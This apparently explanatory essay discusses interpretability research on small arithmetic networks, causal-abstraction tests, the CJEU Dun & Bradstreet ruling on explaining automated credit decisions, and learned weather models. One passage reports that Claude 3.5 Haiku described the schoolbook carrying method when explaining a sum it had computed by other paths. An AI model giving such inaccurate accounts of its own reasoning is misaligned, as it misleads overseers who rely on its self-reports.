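The method fails for opposite numbers. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, even though their sums differ. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, but some come close, and the network uses several circles to compensate. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the network got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

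In the network with constant attention, the scores for right answers did depend on how far apart the two numbers were. When Zhong and colleagues isolated each circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores, and the clock formula for about 75%. Someone who had tried only the clock formula might have been satisfied with 75%.

Nanda's frequency removals would not have distinguished the two methods either. Both use a few circles and contain the term cos(x + y − z), so a network using either would perform worse without its main frequencies. The removals help explain why the network relies on these five frequencies rather than others, but not why it would multiply coordinates rather than average them.

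The pizza account also left unexplained how the neurons double the angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues established the doubling step by listing the neuron layer's output for every possible input. They therefore had a phenomenal model of one step inside their mechanism. The 2024 paper describes the neurons as carrying out numerical integration, which estimates a total by adding up many small pieces.

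In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one strategy, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Suppose we want a number between 0 and 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder leaves several candidates, but only 10 fits both. Each frequency in the network also favours a group of answers, though less sharply than a remainder does, and together the frequencies single out one.

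Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the two kinds of transformer also match in their details. They trained hundreds of networks and examined ones that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the supposed clock network, the signals reaching the neurons formed a filled disc, as the pizza method predicts, rather than a circle. The neurons also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, which was supposed to indicate the pizza method. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

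This is good evidence against the clock's multiplication step in these networks, though it relies on a simplified model of the neurons. It is consistent with most of the 2023 account, including the circles, the few frequencies and the way the network scores answers. Whether the networks use "the same algorithm" also depends partly on how much detail counts as part of an algorithm, since two networks can share McCracken's strategy but carry it out differently.

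In a related case, the choice of variables made a network look more complicated than it was. Networks that multiply modulo 113 had looked much harder to read than networks that add, because they seemed to use nearly every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to an analysis designed for addition. Multiplication becomes addition when each number is written as a power of the same base, because multiplying powers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1. Since 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, their product is the fifth power, which is 5, the same as 12 modulo 7. When the researchers put the numbers in the order of such powers, only a few frequencies stood out, and the network turned out to multiply by adding exponents.

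### Testing an account by swapping states

Researchers disagreed about the clock and the pizza for two years even though every weight was public, so it would help to have a general test of whether an account of a network's internals is right. Geiger and colleagues test accounts using *causal abstraction*. A researcher proposes a simple account with a few variables and a way to translate the network's internal states into values of those variables. The account passes if changing the network's states always has the effect the account predicts.

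One of their examples, slightly simplified, is a network with four inputs, each 0 or 1. It answers yes if both pairs of inputs match or neither does, and no if only one pair matches. The proposed account has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second pair does, and a last step compares them. In the network, the first two neurons compute the difference between the first two inputs, one in each direction, with negative results set to zero. Both are therefore 0 if the inputs match, and one of them is 1 if they don't. Another two neurons do the same for the second pair. If s is the sum of the first two neurons and t is the sum of the other two, the later layers compute

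|s − t| − 0.99(s + t)

and the answer is yes if this is zero or less.

Given 1, 1, 0, 1, only the first pair matches, so s is 0, t is 1 and the result is 0.01, which means no. If we then run the network on 1, 0, 0, 0 and copy the states of its first two neurons into the run on 1, 1, 0, 1, the network should, according to the account, behave as if neither pair matched and answer yes. In the calculation, s and t are now both 1 and the result is −1.98, which means yes.

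Researchers call this swap an *interchange intervention*, and they score an account by the share of swaps whose result it predicts correctly. The test is stricter than comparing outputs, which could not distinguish the two accounts of the rooms joined by ducts. But *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where in the network each variable is. To show that, the translation must also give each variable its own group of neurons, as it does here.

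### Thousands of readings of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether tests like these single out one explanation. They trained a tiny network, with two middle layers of three neurons each, to compute *exclusive or* (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to list every part that might compute XOR.

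They first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when the rest is removed, and found 85. Then they tried to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR. Each circuit had about 536 consistent readings on average, for a total of 45,543.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for it in the network. Many algorithms compute XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They tested two algorithms using swaps and found 159 ways to match them to neurons with a perfect score, including at least one for each algorithm.

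Larger networks had more rival accounts. As the middle layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. None of the trained networks had exactly one circuit reading.

These numbers make the disagreement look larger than it is in one respect. A network can contain several parts that could each compute XOR alone, as an aeroplane may have two engines that could each keep it in the air. All 85 claims that a particular part would compute XOR alone are true together. They conflict only if each part is taken to be how the whole network computes XOR. But two incompatible readings of the same neurons do conflict.

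The task may also be too small for us to tell the accounts apart. Two true-or-false inputs give only four cases, and so only 16 ordered pairs of runs to swap between. Méloux and colleagues found fewer readings when they trained a network to compute several logic functions at once, though the decline levelled off after four. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits, so size by itself doesn't remove the problem.

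Méloux and colleagues suggest several responses. One is to accept many explanations as long as each helps people predict or control the network. Another is to set a stricter standard, such as requiring an explanation to justify leaving out the parts it doesn't mention. They doubt that choosing the simplest circuit would be enough, because it seems arbitrary to reject an explanation for having one more neuron than its rival.

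The first response works only where the explanations agree about whatever someone wants to predict or control. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits that researchers could reach through different reasonable analysis choices and found that they were not functionally interchangeable, so someone who wants to change a network has to know which circuit to trust.

### When the translation does the computing

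Networks often spread a piece of information over many neurons, so researchers look for it in combinations of neurons. They translate a layer's activity into new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates between runs, and convert the result back. Most researchers allow only *linear* translations, such as rotating the axes, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) challenged the translation step by asking what happens without that restriction.

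They proved that, under certain assumptions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task if the translation between them is flexible enough. The main assumptions are that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input, and that for each possible output, every layer has some pattern of activity that produces it. The translation can then recover the inputs from the layer, run the algorithm itself, and write in activity that produces the required output, so the swap test succeeds because the translation does the computing.

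In experiments, the trick worked even on networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and then picks the right one. With flexible translations, it matched untrained models with random weights in 100% of swaps.

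The obvious reply is to allow only linear translations. In the largest model, these came close to a perfect match only after full training, and they generally worked better when the model performed better. However, linear translations can miss information that a network stores in other ways, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

Another reply is to test the translation on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible translation on some names and tested it on others, it failed on the new ones. Geiger and colleagues likewise think that prediction and generalisation are the best guide to which translations to accept. This seems the better reply, because it requires what Woodward calls invariance. A translation that works only for the names in its training set is weak evidence of how the model handles names.

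*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, shows that linear translations can mislead too. Its example is a hypothetical language model that picks "is" for singular subjects and "are" for plural ones. Someone adds a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but whose output connects to nothing, so the model's behavior doesn't change.

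Suppose this neuron is at −2 for a man and 2 for a woman, and another signal, which does control the verb, is at −1 for singular and 1 for plural. A researcher who treats their sum as one variable gets −3 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman". Swapping the second value into the first sentence raises the sum by 4, so the translation adds 2 to each signal. The verb signal moves from −1 to 1, and the model says "are". The subject's gender seems to control the verb, although the model never uses gender.

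By Woodward's definition, this swap is not an intervention on gender, because it also changed the verb signal directly. The definition is harder to apply to a real network, because researchers have to know which signals are separate before they can tell whether a swap has mixed them. The 2026 paper found such false features in real models tested on grammar and two-digit addition.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

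In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They replaced many of the model's computations with a larger set of more readable features, followed how these features influence one another, and tested such tracings by changing features in the original model. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, and the other computes its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Only one of any ten consecutive numbers ends in 5, so the last digit and a close enough estimate together give 95.

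When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and add the tens. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing them. It may have produced its description without using the paths that did the sum.

Their tracing is also an interpretation of the internals, and it captures only part of what the model computes. The work on rival circuits and false features is a reason to be cautious about its details. But distinguishing two parallel paths from column-by-column addition with a carry doesn't require a unique account of every neuron. The researchers examined the internals to find out which method the model had used, because they couldn't tell from the answer, which is 95 either way, and the model's own explanation described the wrong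 method.

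## A refused phone contract: the formula, or what would have changed the result

A company can also explain a decision in a way that doesn't match how it was made. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, identified in court papers as CK, a contract that would have cost her 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rated her as not creditworthy. But when CK tried to find out why, the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

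Her case led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment on what people can demand to know about automated decisions. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people significantly affected by such a decision have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK this information. The company replied that its method was a trade secret and that it had already told her enough by disclosing her score and saying that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court found that this didn't let her understand how the company had arrived at the score. The company still told her nothing more, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK then went to the city's Administrative Court, which had to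 decide what the company was required to tell her.

### What the expert wanted

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum that the company should disclose:

- the personal data about CK that it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind her score
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

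To let CK check all this, the company should also provide a list of scores from the six months before and the six months after hers, calculated by the same rule.

According to the Vienna court's order referring the case to Luxembourg (Verwaltungsgericht Wien, 2022), the expert included the intervals because CK needed them to understand both the actual and the possible influence of each factor. If, for example, the company gave 10 points to everyone aged 25 to 34 and 20 to everyone aged 35 to 44, a woman of 33 who knew both intervals could see what her age contributed to her score and what it would have contributed had she been 35. The expert therefore wanted a general rule and answers to some what-if questions, which is close to what Woodward requires of an explanation.

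### What the Court decided

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 that CK can require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to obtain a particular result, such as a credit profile. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, and it must let her understand which of her data the company used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how the company used them. The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse the company from explaining it.

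According to paragraph 59 of the judgment, neither "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" nor a detailed description of every step is an adequate explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. According to paragraph 62, the Vienna court could find that telling CK the extent to which different data would have changed the result is transparent and intelligible enough.

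The Court allowed counterfactual explanations without ruling that they are better than explanations of the mechanism. Under paragraph 59, a company can't simply hand over a complex formula, but it may disclose one along with an explanation. Paragraph 62 permits the Vienna court to accept a counterfactual explanation, which must still describe what the company actually did. The judgment also entitles people to an explanation of "the functioning of the mechanism involved" as well as of the result, and a few true counterfactuals that left CK with no idea of the procedure would not obviously satisfy this. Even paragraph 62 refers to the extent to which a variation in the data would have changed the result, which seems to require more than a single alternative.

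The Court also addressed the conflict between the good rating reported to CK and the bad one that led to the refusal. If the two results differed, the company must explain why. CK's question is then why she was rated not creditworthy rather than a very good risk, and an account of the good rating alone cannot answer this contrastive question.

A company that considers part of the information a trade secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. The Court rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied people access whenever it would endanger a trade secret.

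Within two weeks, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers about the judgment. It warned that a general description of a scoring method would probably not be enough, and that the explanation must concern the individual's own case. It mentioned counterfactual information as one possibility and reminded companies that it can fine them. The privacy group noyb (2025) has since published an Austrian decision against a company that gave a person no meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision.

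In June 2026 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), limited who can use the right. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019, and he later asked the credit agency to explain the logic behind it. A lower court ruled for him because the score could have affected him. The Supreme Administrative Court overturned this ruling because the right requires an actual automated decision with a legal or similarly serious effect, and the lower court hadn't established that there was one. This makes sense if the purpose of the right is to explain a particular result, because without a decision there is nothing to explain. But it doesn't help people who want to know how a score works before anyone uses it against them.

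### Two changes that each reverse a refusal

Paragraph 62 describes a kind of explanation similar to one that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed eight years earlier in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because the applicant earns £30,000 a year, and that it would have offered the loan if the applicant earned £45,000. The three researchers want such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it, or find out what to change before they apply again. The bank doesn't have to reveal its formula, and the applicant doesn't have to follow a calculation that may involve millions of numbers.

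An invented score shows how this works. Suppose a phone company calculates

score = income in thousands of euros + 4 × years at current address

and approves anyone with at least 50 points. An applicant who earns 30,000 euros and has lived at the same address for two years gets 30 + 8 = 38 points, so the company refuses. With an income of 42,000 euros, the score would have been 42 + 8 = 50. With five years at the same address, it would have been 30 + 20 = 50. Either change alone would have reversed the decision, and so would a combination of 34,000 euros and four years.

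All three statements are true, so the company has to choose which to give. Wachter and colleagues generally favour the smallest change, though they think giving several different ones may be more helpful. To compare a change in euros with a change in years, they suggest dividing each change by how much that factor typically varies among the people in the data. If incomes typically vary by 10,000 euros and time at an address by two years, then 12,000 euros more counts as 1.2 and three years more counts as 1.5, so the company would mention income. If time at an address typically varies by four years, three years more counts as only 0.75, and the company would mention the address. The choice can therefore depend on the other people in the data, even when the applicant and the formula stay the same.

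The choice of distance measure also mattered when Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race. For each of five students, they looked for the nearest alternative that would have received an average prediction. One Black student had an earlier grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. When they measured distance in raw units, the nearest alternative was a white student with a grade average of 5.3, above the usual American maximum of 4, and an exam score of 28.9. When they took typical variation into account, it was a white student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 33.5.

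A counterfactual can be true and still be bad advice. If our applicant finds a job that pays 42,000 euros but has to move to another city for it, the score becomes 42 + 0 = 42, and the company refuses again. The statement about income was true because it assumed the address stayed the same, but the applicant couldn't earn more without moving. Wachter and colleagues avoid modelling such connections because accurate causal models are hard to build. *Counterfactual Explainability of Black-Box Prediction Models* (Gao and Zhao, 2025) proposes a measure of how much inputs matter that allows them to affect one another, but it requires a diagram of those causal relationships.

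### What single counterfactuals leave out

Suppose the phone company instead approves anyone who earns at least 42,000 euros or has lived at the same address for at least five years. It would still refuse our applicant, and either of the two single changes would still reverse the decision. But someone with 34,000 euros and four years at an address gets 50 points and passes under the original formula, while the new rule excludes them. Someone with 20,000 euros and five years at an address gets only 40 points under the formula but passes under the new rule. An applicant who knows only the two single changes can't tell which rule the company uses.

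White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, raise this objection with the example of Mr Jones, who earns $32,000 and would get a loan if he earned $35,000. He doesn't learn from this counterfactual whether his income makes any difference below $35,000, or whether $34,000 would be enough if he also enrolled on an MBA. They adopt Woodward's standard, so they require an equation relating the inputs to the output as well as the individual counterfactuals that follow from it.

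White and d'Avila Garcez's software, CLEAR, fits an approximate equation to a model's behaviour around one case and reports how accurate the equation is. In one example, a model gave a person a 26% probability of earning more than $50,000. For someone who was married but otherwise the same, the model gave 57% and CLEAR's equation gave 61%. Users can see this error of four percentage points. White and d'Avila Garcez accept that such equations may be too complicated for a bank's customers, who may only want to know which factors mattered most.

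*Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* (Buijsman, 2022) defends the same standard with the example of a window broken by a baseball. "It would not have broken if the ball had been slower" seems to explain something, but only because we infer that glass breaks above a certain speed. The window would also have survived if the earth had been much more massive, because the ball would have hit the ground first. We learn very little from that counterfactual unless we know about gravity. Buijsman concludes that a counterfactual helps only if it suggests a reasonable rule, and with a complicated model people may easily infer the wrong one. For example, an image classifier labelled a picture of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel "banana", but got it right when the shovel was red or blue. The change is small, but it's hard to know what to conclude from it without a more general account of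 how the model uses colour.

Counterfactuals can also leave out a factor. In the law school example, with typical variation taken into account, the nearest alternative for both Black students included being white, while for the three white students it involved only the exam. Those three could conclude that the network ignores race. Wachter and colleagues warn against this inference because a counterfactual shows only some of the factors a decision depends on.

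Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that no method of choosing counterfactuals can have every property people might want. They define nine such properties and identify seven impossible combinations of them. Their example is a program that decides where to take a friend. It chooses the beach if the weather is hot. It chooses the mountains if the weather is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if it is freezing and the friend likes skiing. Otherwise it chooses the cinema.

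Suppose every explanation must cite at least one fact about the case, and all cases with the same decision must get the same explanation. A mild day with a climber and a freezing day with a skier both lead to the decision to go to the mountains, but the two cases have no fact in common, so no explanation can meet both requirements.

Another combination fails because it sometimes leaves us with nothing to cite. Suppose we want to cite facts about the case that would change the decision if they were changed in any way. On a hot day, we can cite the temperature, because the program never chooses the beach in other weather. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, the program chooses the cinema. We can't cite the weather, the friend's hobby or both together, because the program would still choose the cinema if the weather were mild, if the friend liked climbing, or if the weather were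 mild and the friend liked skiing.

Nearly all existing methods aim for something weaker, a change that reverses the decision while everything else stays the same. On the freezing day, the program would have chosen the mountains if the friend had liked skiing, but on a mild day it chooses the cinema even for a friend who likes skiing. The statements to our phone applicant have the same weakness. Five years at the same address is enough with an income of 30,000 euros, but with 29,000 the score is 49 and the company refuses.

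These theorems restrict which counterfactuals a method can supply. They are less of a problem for someone who knows the program's rule, because the rule is only three sentences long and anyone can derive all of these counterfactuals from it. Nobody has such a short rule for a large neural network.

### Showing people the coefficients

For a simple model, a company could publish the equation. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing a model's equation helps people use the model. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

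The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some saw the model's coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features of an apartment or eight. A further group had no model. Everyone with a model saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference between these groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

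People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. They would have done better to follow its predictions, since the model was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments.

The last apartment was a test of whether people could spot a mistake. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms regardless of whether anyone would want them. People who saw the coefficients corrected this overestimate less than people who didn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 people and prices a tenth as high.

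Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran two further experiments to find the reason. When 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, the coefficients no longer made a difference. In the final experiment, with 800 people, half the participants saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the coefficients again corrected the model less when there was no warning, but there was no significant difference among those who were warned. The researchers suggest that the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd apartment. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients also did worst on ordinary apartments, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

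These results are good evidence against the assumption that showing people a formula helps them catch its errors. They don't show that internals are useless for finding errors, because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the coefficients to design the test. The researchers saw that the model put a high value on bathrooms regardless of the rest of the apartment, so they invented an apartment with too many. They point out that this would have been harder with a black box. Studying a formula to find out where it fails is a different job from pricing a dozen apartments in a row. The experiments also covered only one kind of model and one task.

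Buijsman discusses two 2021 studies that compared other kinds of explanation. Van der Waa and colleagues gave some people two example cases with each decision and gave others a rule, for instance that the system would have advised a normal dose of insulin if the person had drunk at most one unit of alcohol. The examples didn't help people identify the deciding factor or predict what the system would do. The rules helped people identify the factor but not predict what the system would do, perhaps because each rule covered only one decision. Chromik and colleagues found that people who saw explanations of several decisions drew general conclusions from them that were usually wrong.

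On 17 March 2026 the German credit agency SCHUFA introduced a credit score with a public formula. Fiedler (2026) reports in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* that consumers can calculate the score themselves. According to the consumer finance guide Biallo (2026), it awards points on twelve criteria. SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent credit score. In June, however, the consumer federation vzbv (2026) published complaints from people whose ratings had fallen. One person whose rating was now only "good" could see no change for the worse in their finances and called the drop neither transparent nor justified.

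This reaction is reasonable, though a collection of complaints can't show how common it is. The person wants to know why their rating fell to "good", and answering that requires the old formula as well as the new one. The points only explain why the new formula gives them "good" rather than "excellent". They also don't show why a criterion is worth 50 points rather than 30. That would take quantitative motivation, such as evidence about how well people with different records later repaid their debts.

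### Checking that an explanation is true

Without access to a company's model, outsiders can't check whether the counterfactuals the company gives people are true. An applicant who hears that 42,000 euros would have been enough has to take the company's word for it. This is a better reason for companies to disclose internals than making decisions easier to understand. The Verwaltungsgericht Wien thought it highly probable that Dun & Bradstreet's information about CK was false, because the phone operator had drawn the opposite conclusion from the rating it received. The court argued that the right to information would be worthless if companies could give wrong information without anyone being able to check it.

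Publishing a formula isn't enough, because a company could publish one it didn't use. Our phone applicant got 38 points. The company could claim that the score is income in thousands plus 4 times the years at an address, or that it is 19 times the years at an address, and both formulas give 38. A second person, with 40,000 euros and one year at an address, would get 44 points under the first formula and 19 under the second. The expert wanted a year's worth of other people's scores because it is much harder to find a false formula that fits hundreds of results than one that fits a single result. But the GDPR protects those people's data too, so the Vienna court asked whether an authority or a court could do the checking instead.

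An inspector could also test a counterfactual without reading the formula, by entering an income of 42,000 euros and seeing whether the program approves. One run is enough to check that a stated change reverses a decision, but checking that no smaller change would have done so can be much harder. Amgoud and Cooper prove that this second problem is co-NP-complete for programs that can be any logical formula with yes-or-no inputs, so no known method is quick in every case, even for someone who has the formula.

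The need for verification is therefore a reason to give inspectors access to the model, though this may mean running it rather than reading it. If the formula is simple, an inspector who reads it can see at once whether race or address is a factor, whereas one who only runs tests could miss a factor that matters in a few cases. Reading the weights of a large neural network reveals much less, and the main benefit of having them may be that the inspector can run the network without the company's help. In either case, the inspector also needs records showing that the company used this model for the decision.

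The company has to explain what it "actually applied", and a false counterfactual would fail that requirement. But the Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list or hold that CK must be able to verify the explanation herself. The GDPR gives data protection authorities the power to obtain any information they need for their work, so CK could receive a short explanation while the authority examines the formula and tests it on other people's scores. That would fit the apartment experiments, in which the coefficients distracted the public but helped researchers looking for the model's weak points.

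It would work only if the authority tested the formula. The judgment requires companies to hand over alleged trade secrets so that an authority or court can decide how much the customer may see. An authority could make that decision without recalculating a score, and a false explanation would then go unnoticed.

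## A storm forecast from a learned model: explaining the output and explaining the storm

The phone operator refused CK a contract because of her credit score, so explaining the score explains much of the refusal. But a storm doesn't depend on its forecast, so explaining why a model predicted high winds in the Bay of Biscay doesn't explain why the winds blew there.

In February 2010 the cyclone Xynthia formed near the Azores, crossed Portugal and Spain, and killed more than 50 people in Europe. In *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) compared two 36-hour forecasts of its winds over the Bay of Biscay, one from the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and one from the Spherical Fourier Neural Operator (SFNO), a neural network trained on global weather data from 1979 to 2015. The researchers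 measured the winds by their kinetic energy, which is half the square of the wind speed, so a wind of 20 metres per second counts as 200. The typical error was 82 for the physics-based model and 58 for the network. The network's training data included Xynthia, and its forecast started from the same data set that the researchers used to judge both forecasts, so its lower error doesn't show that it is better in general.

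A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how the air in them moves. It uses the Navier-Stokes equations, which apply Newton's laws of motion to fluids, along with equations for heat and moisture. For clouds and other things smaller than a box, it uses *parameterisations*, which are simplified formulas for their average effect.

SFNO starts from 73 quantities, such as temperature and wind at various heights, on a grid of about a million points. From these roughly 76 million numbers, it calculates the same quantities six hours later, without having been given an equation for how air moves. It then takes its own output as the next input, so a 36-hour forecast needs six rounds.

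### How good learned forecasts are

Google DeepMind's hurricane model currently has the strongest record. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was trained on global weather data and nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. The model produces 50 or more forecasts at a time to show the range of possibilities. For cyclones in 2023 and 2024, its average forecast of a storm's position five days ahead was off by 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for ECMWF's set of physics-based forecasts. That gives about 30 hours of extra warning. Its three-day forecasts of maximum wind speed were also 3.75 knots more accurate than those of a specialised American hurricane model, an improvement that took physics-based models about ten years to achieve.

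DeepMind has published the model's predictions in real time since June 2025. That year, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center began using them for their official forecasts. Alet and colleagues report that other tropical cyclone centres have quickly adopted them too.

Physics-based models are still useful to forecasters. The center relies on averages of several models, and when Alet and colleagues simulated adding their model, the averages became 28% more accurate for a storm's path but only 6% more accurate for its strength. At long range, the center's existing average predicted strength better than the new model did alone.

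### What written equations leave unexplained

A physics-based simulation of Xynthia derives the storm from laws and starting conditions, much as Hempel and Oppenheim required of an explanation. But, as with an atom-by-atom account of Putnam's peg, someone could check every step without learning what mattered, such as whether the moisture near the Azores strengthened the winds more than the temperature did.

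Climate scientists have learned to explain parts of what their simulations do. O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, distinguish three kinds of understanding that a researcher can have of a model:

- *Instrumental understanding* is knowing how well the model performs, for example its error rate on a test.
- *Statistical understanding* is knowing how its outputs vary with its inputs.
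- *Component-level understanding* is knowing which part of the model causes an error or a success.

In the early 1990s, several climate models implied that the oceans of the Southern Hemisphere carry heat north, towards the equator, when they should carry it towards the pole. Peter Gleckler and colleagues suspected the models' treatment of clouds, so they replaced the simulated effect of clouds on radiation with observed values. The heat then flowed the right way, which showed that the error depended on how the models treated clouds. More recently, an American climate model called CESM2 became unstable when researchers used it to simulate the last ice age, although its predecessor had remained stable. Going back to the predecessor's formulas for cloud particles fixed the instability and led the researchers to discover that some particle concentrations were wrong.

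These explanations are of the models' outputs, since the real ocean never carried its heat the wrong way. Component-level understanding can still support an explanation of the world, because researchers have more reason to trust a simulated storm if they know which parts produce it and have checked those parts separately. But the parts of a climate model affect one another so strongly that researchers often can't attribute a result to any one of them. O'Loughlin and colleagues give the example of the Madden–Julian oscillation, a pattern of tropical rain that moves slowly eastwards. Some models produce it and others don't, and it is hard to say why.

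Learned models can have meaningful components too. Boris Bonev and colleagues developed SFNO to fix a faulty component in an earlier network, FourCastNet. FourCastNet used a mathematical tool suited to flat surfaces, which caused errors near the poles, and its forecasts became unstable within about ten days. SFNO uses a tool made for spheres instead, and its forecasts stayed stable for up to a year.

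Tom Beucler and colleagues built layers into a network that force its outputs to conserve energy and water. In a climate like that of the training data, an ordinary network made smaller errors, but in a climate 4°C warmer, the network with the conservation layers did better. A score for violations of the conservation laws rose from about 458 to about 300,000 for the ordinary network and stayed at practically zero for the other. Researchers know why it stayed there, because they designed the layers to do this. A third network, which was only penalised for violations during training, also did well in the warmer climate, so good performance alone would not have shown that a network had such layers.

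### Why explanation tools disagree

For an ordinary network, researchers often use software that scores how much each input contributed to a prediction. These tools can give different, even incompatible, answers about the same prediction. O'Loughlin and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues, in which 84% of the practitioners interviewed had encountered such disagreements in their daily work. In 86% of responses to an online experiment from the same study, people either settled a disagreement by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite tool, or did not know what to do.

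Some of these disagreements arise because the tools measure the effects of different changes to the input. Suppose a network's predicted wind speed rises by one metre per second for each unit of moisture up to 20 units and then stays level. At 30 units, a tool that measures the effect of a tiny change gives moisture a score of zero, while a tool that removes all the moisture gives it a score of 20. Both scores are correct, but a forecaster who wants to know whether a slightly drier day would have had weaker winds needs the score of zero.

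Other disagreements are harder to resolve. Some tools replace the network with a simpler formula near one prediction, and the formula may be wrong. O'Loughlin and colleagues argue that even if all the tools agreed, they would provide only statistical understanding, because they relate inputs to outputs without showing how the network gets from one to the other.

### Putting what-if questions to a learned model

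A more direct test is to ask a network questions whose answers meteorologists already know. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, did this with Pangu-Weather, a network developed by Huawei. They wanted to start from a calm, average atmosphere, make one local change and watch what followed. But the network turns even an average atmosphere into something else. If N(x) is its forecast from a state x, and a is the average state, they therefore subtracted this drift at every step:

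next state = N(x) − [N(a) − a]

When x equals a, the next state is again a, so anything that happens after a local change is due to that change.

In one experiment, researchers placed an area of low pressure over the tropical Atlantic in an average summer. Lows less than about 5 hectopascals below normal pressure did not intensify. Deeper lows grew quickly into hurricanes and moved north-west, as real ones do. When the researchers reran a low that had become a hurricane, this time with no water vapour in the air, it died away.

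In another experiment, they lowered a pressure surface about five kilometres up by 100 metres and left the wind and temperature unchanged. After an hour, air was flowing into the low at about 5 metres per second. After three hours, it had reached 10 metres per second and was turning clockwise. After six, it was blowing almost along the edges of the low. The earth's rotation should deflect air in this way.

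In Hakim and Masanam's experiments, the effects of a local change spread outwards at realistic speeds. They had expected the change to affect the whole globe at once, since nothing in the training prevents that. The realistic spread is good evidence that the network has learned more than a catalogue of past weather maps, because none of its training data looked like these experiments.

Some of these answers may still be wrong about the atmosphere. Theory and observation also support the claim that a hurricane would not have formed in dry air, so meteorologists can accept it. The 5 hPa threshold has less support. Hakim and Masanam did not run the same experiment in a physics-based model, and they describe the agreement with known physics as qualitative. Until someone checks the figure, we know only that it holds for Pangu-Weather's output.

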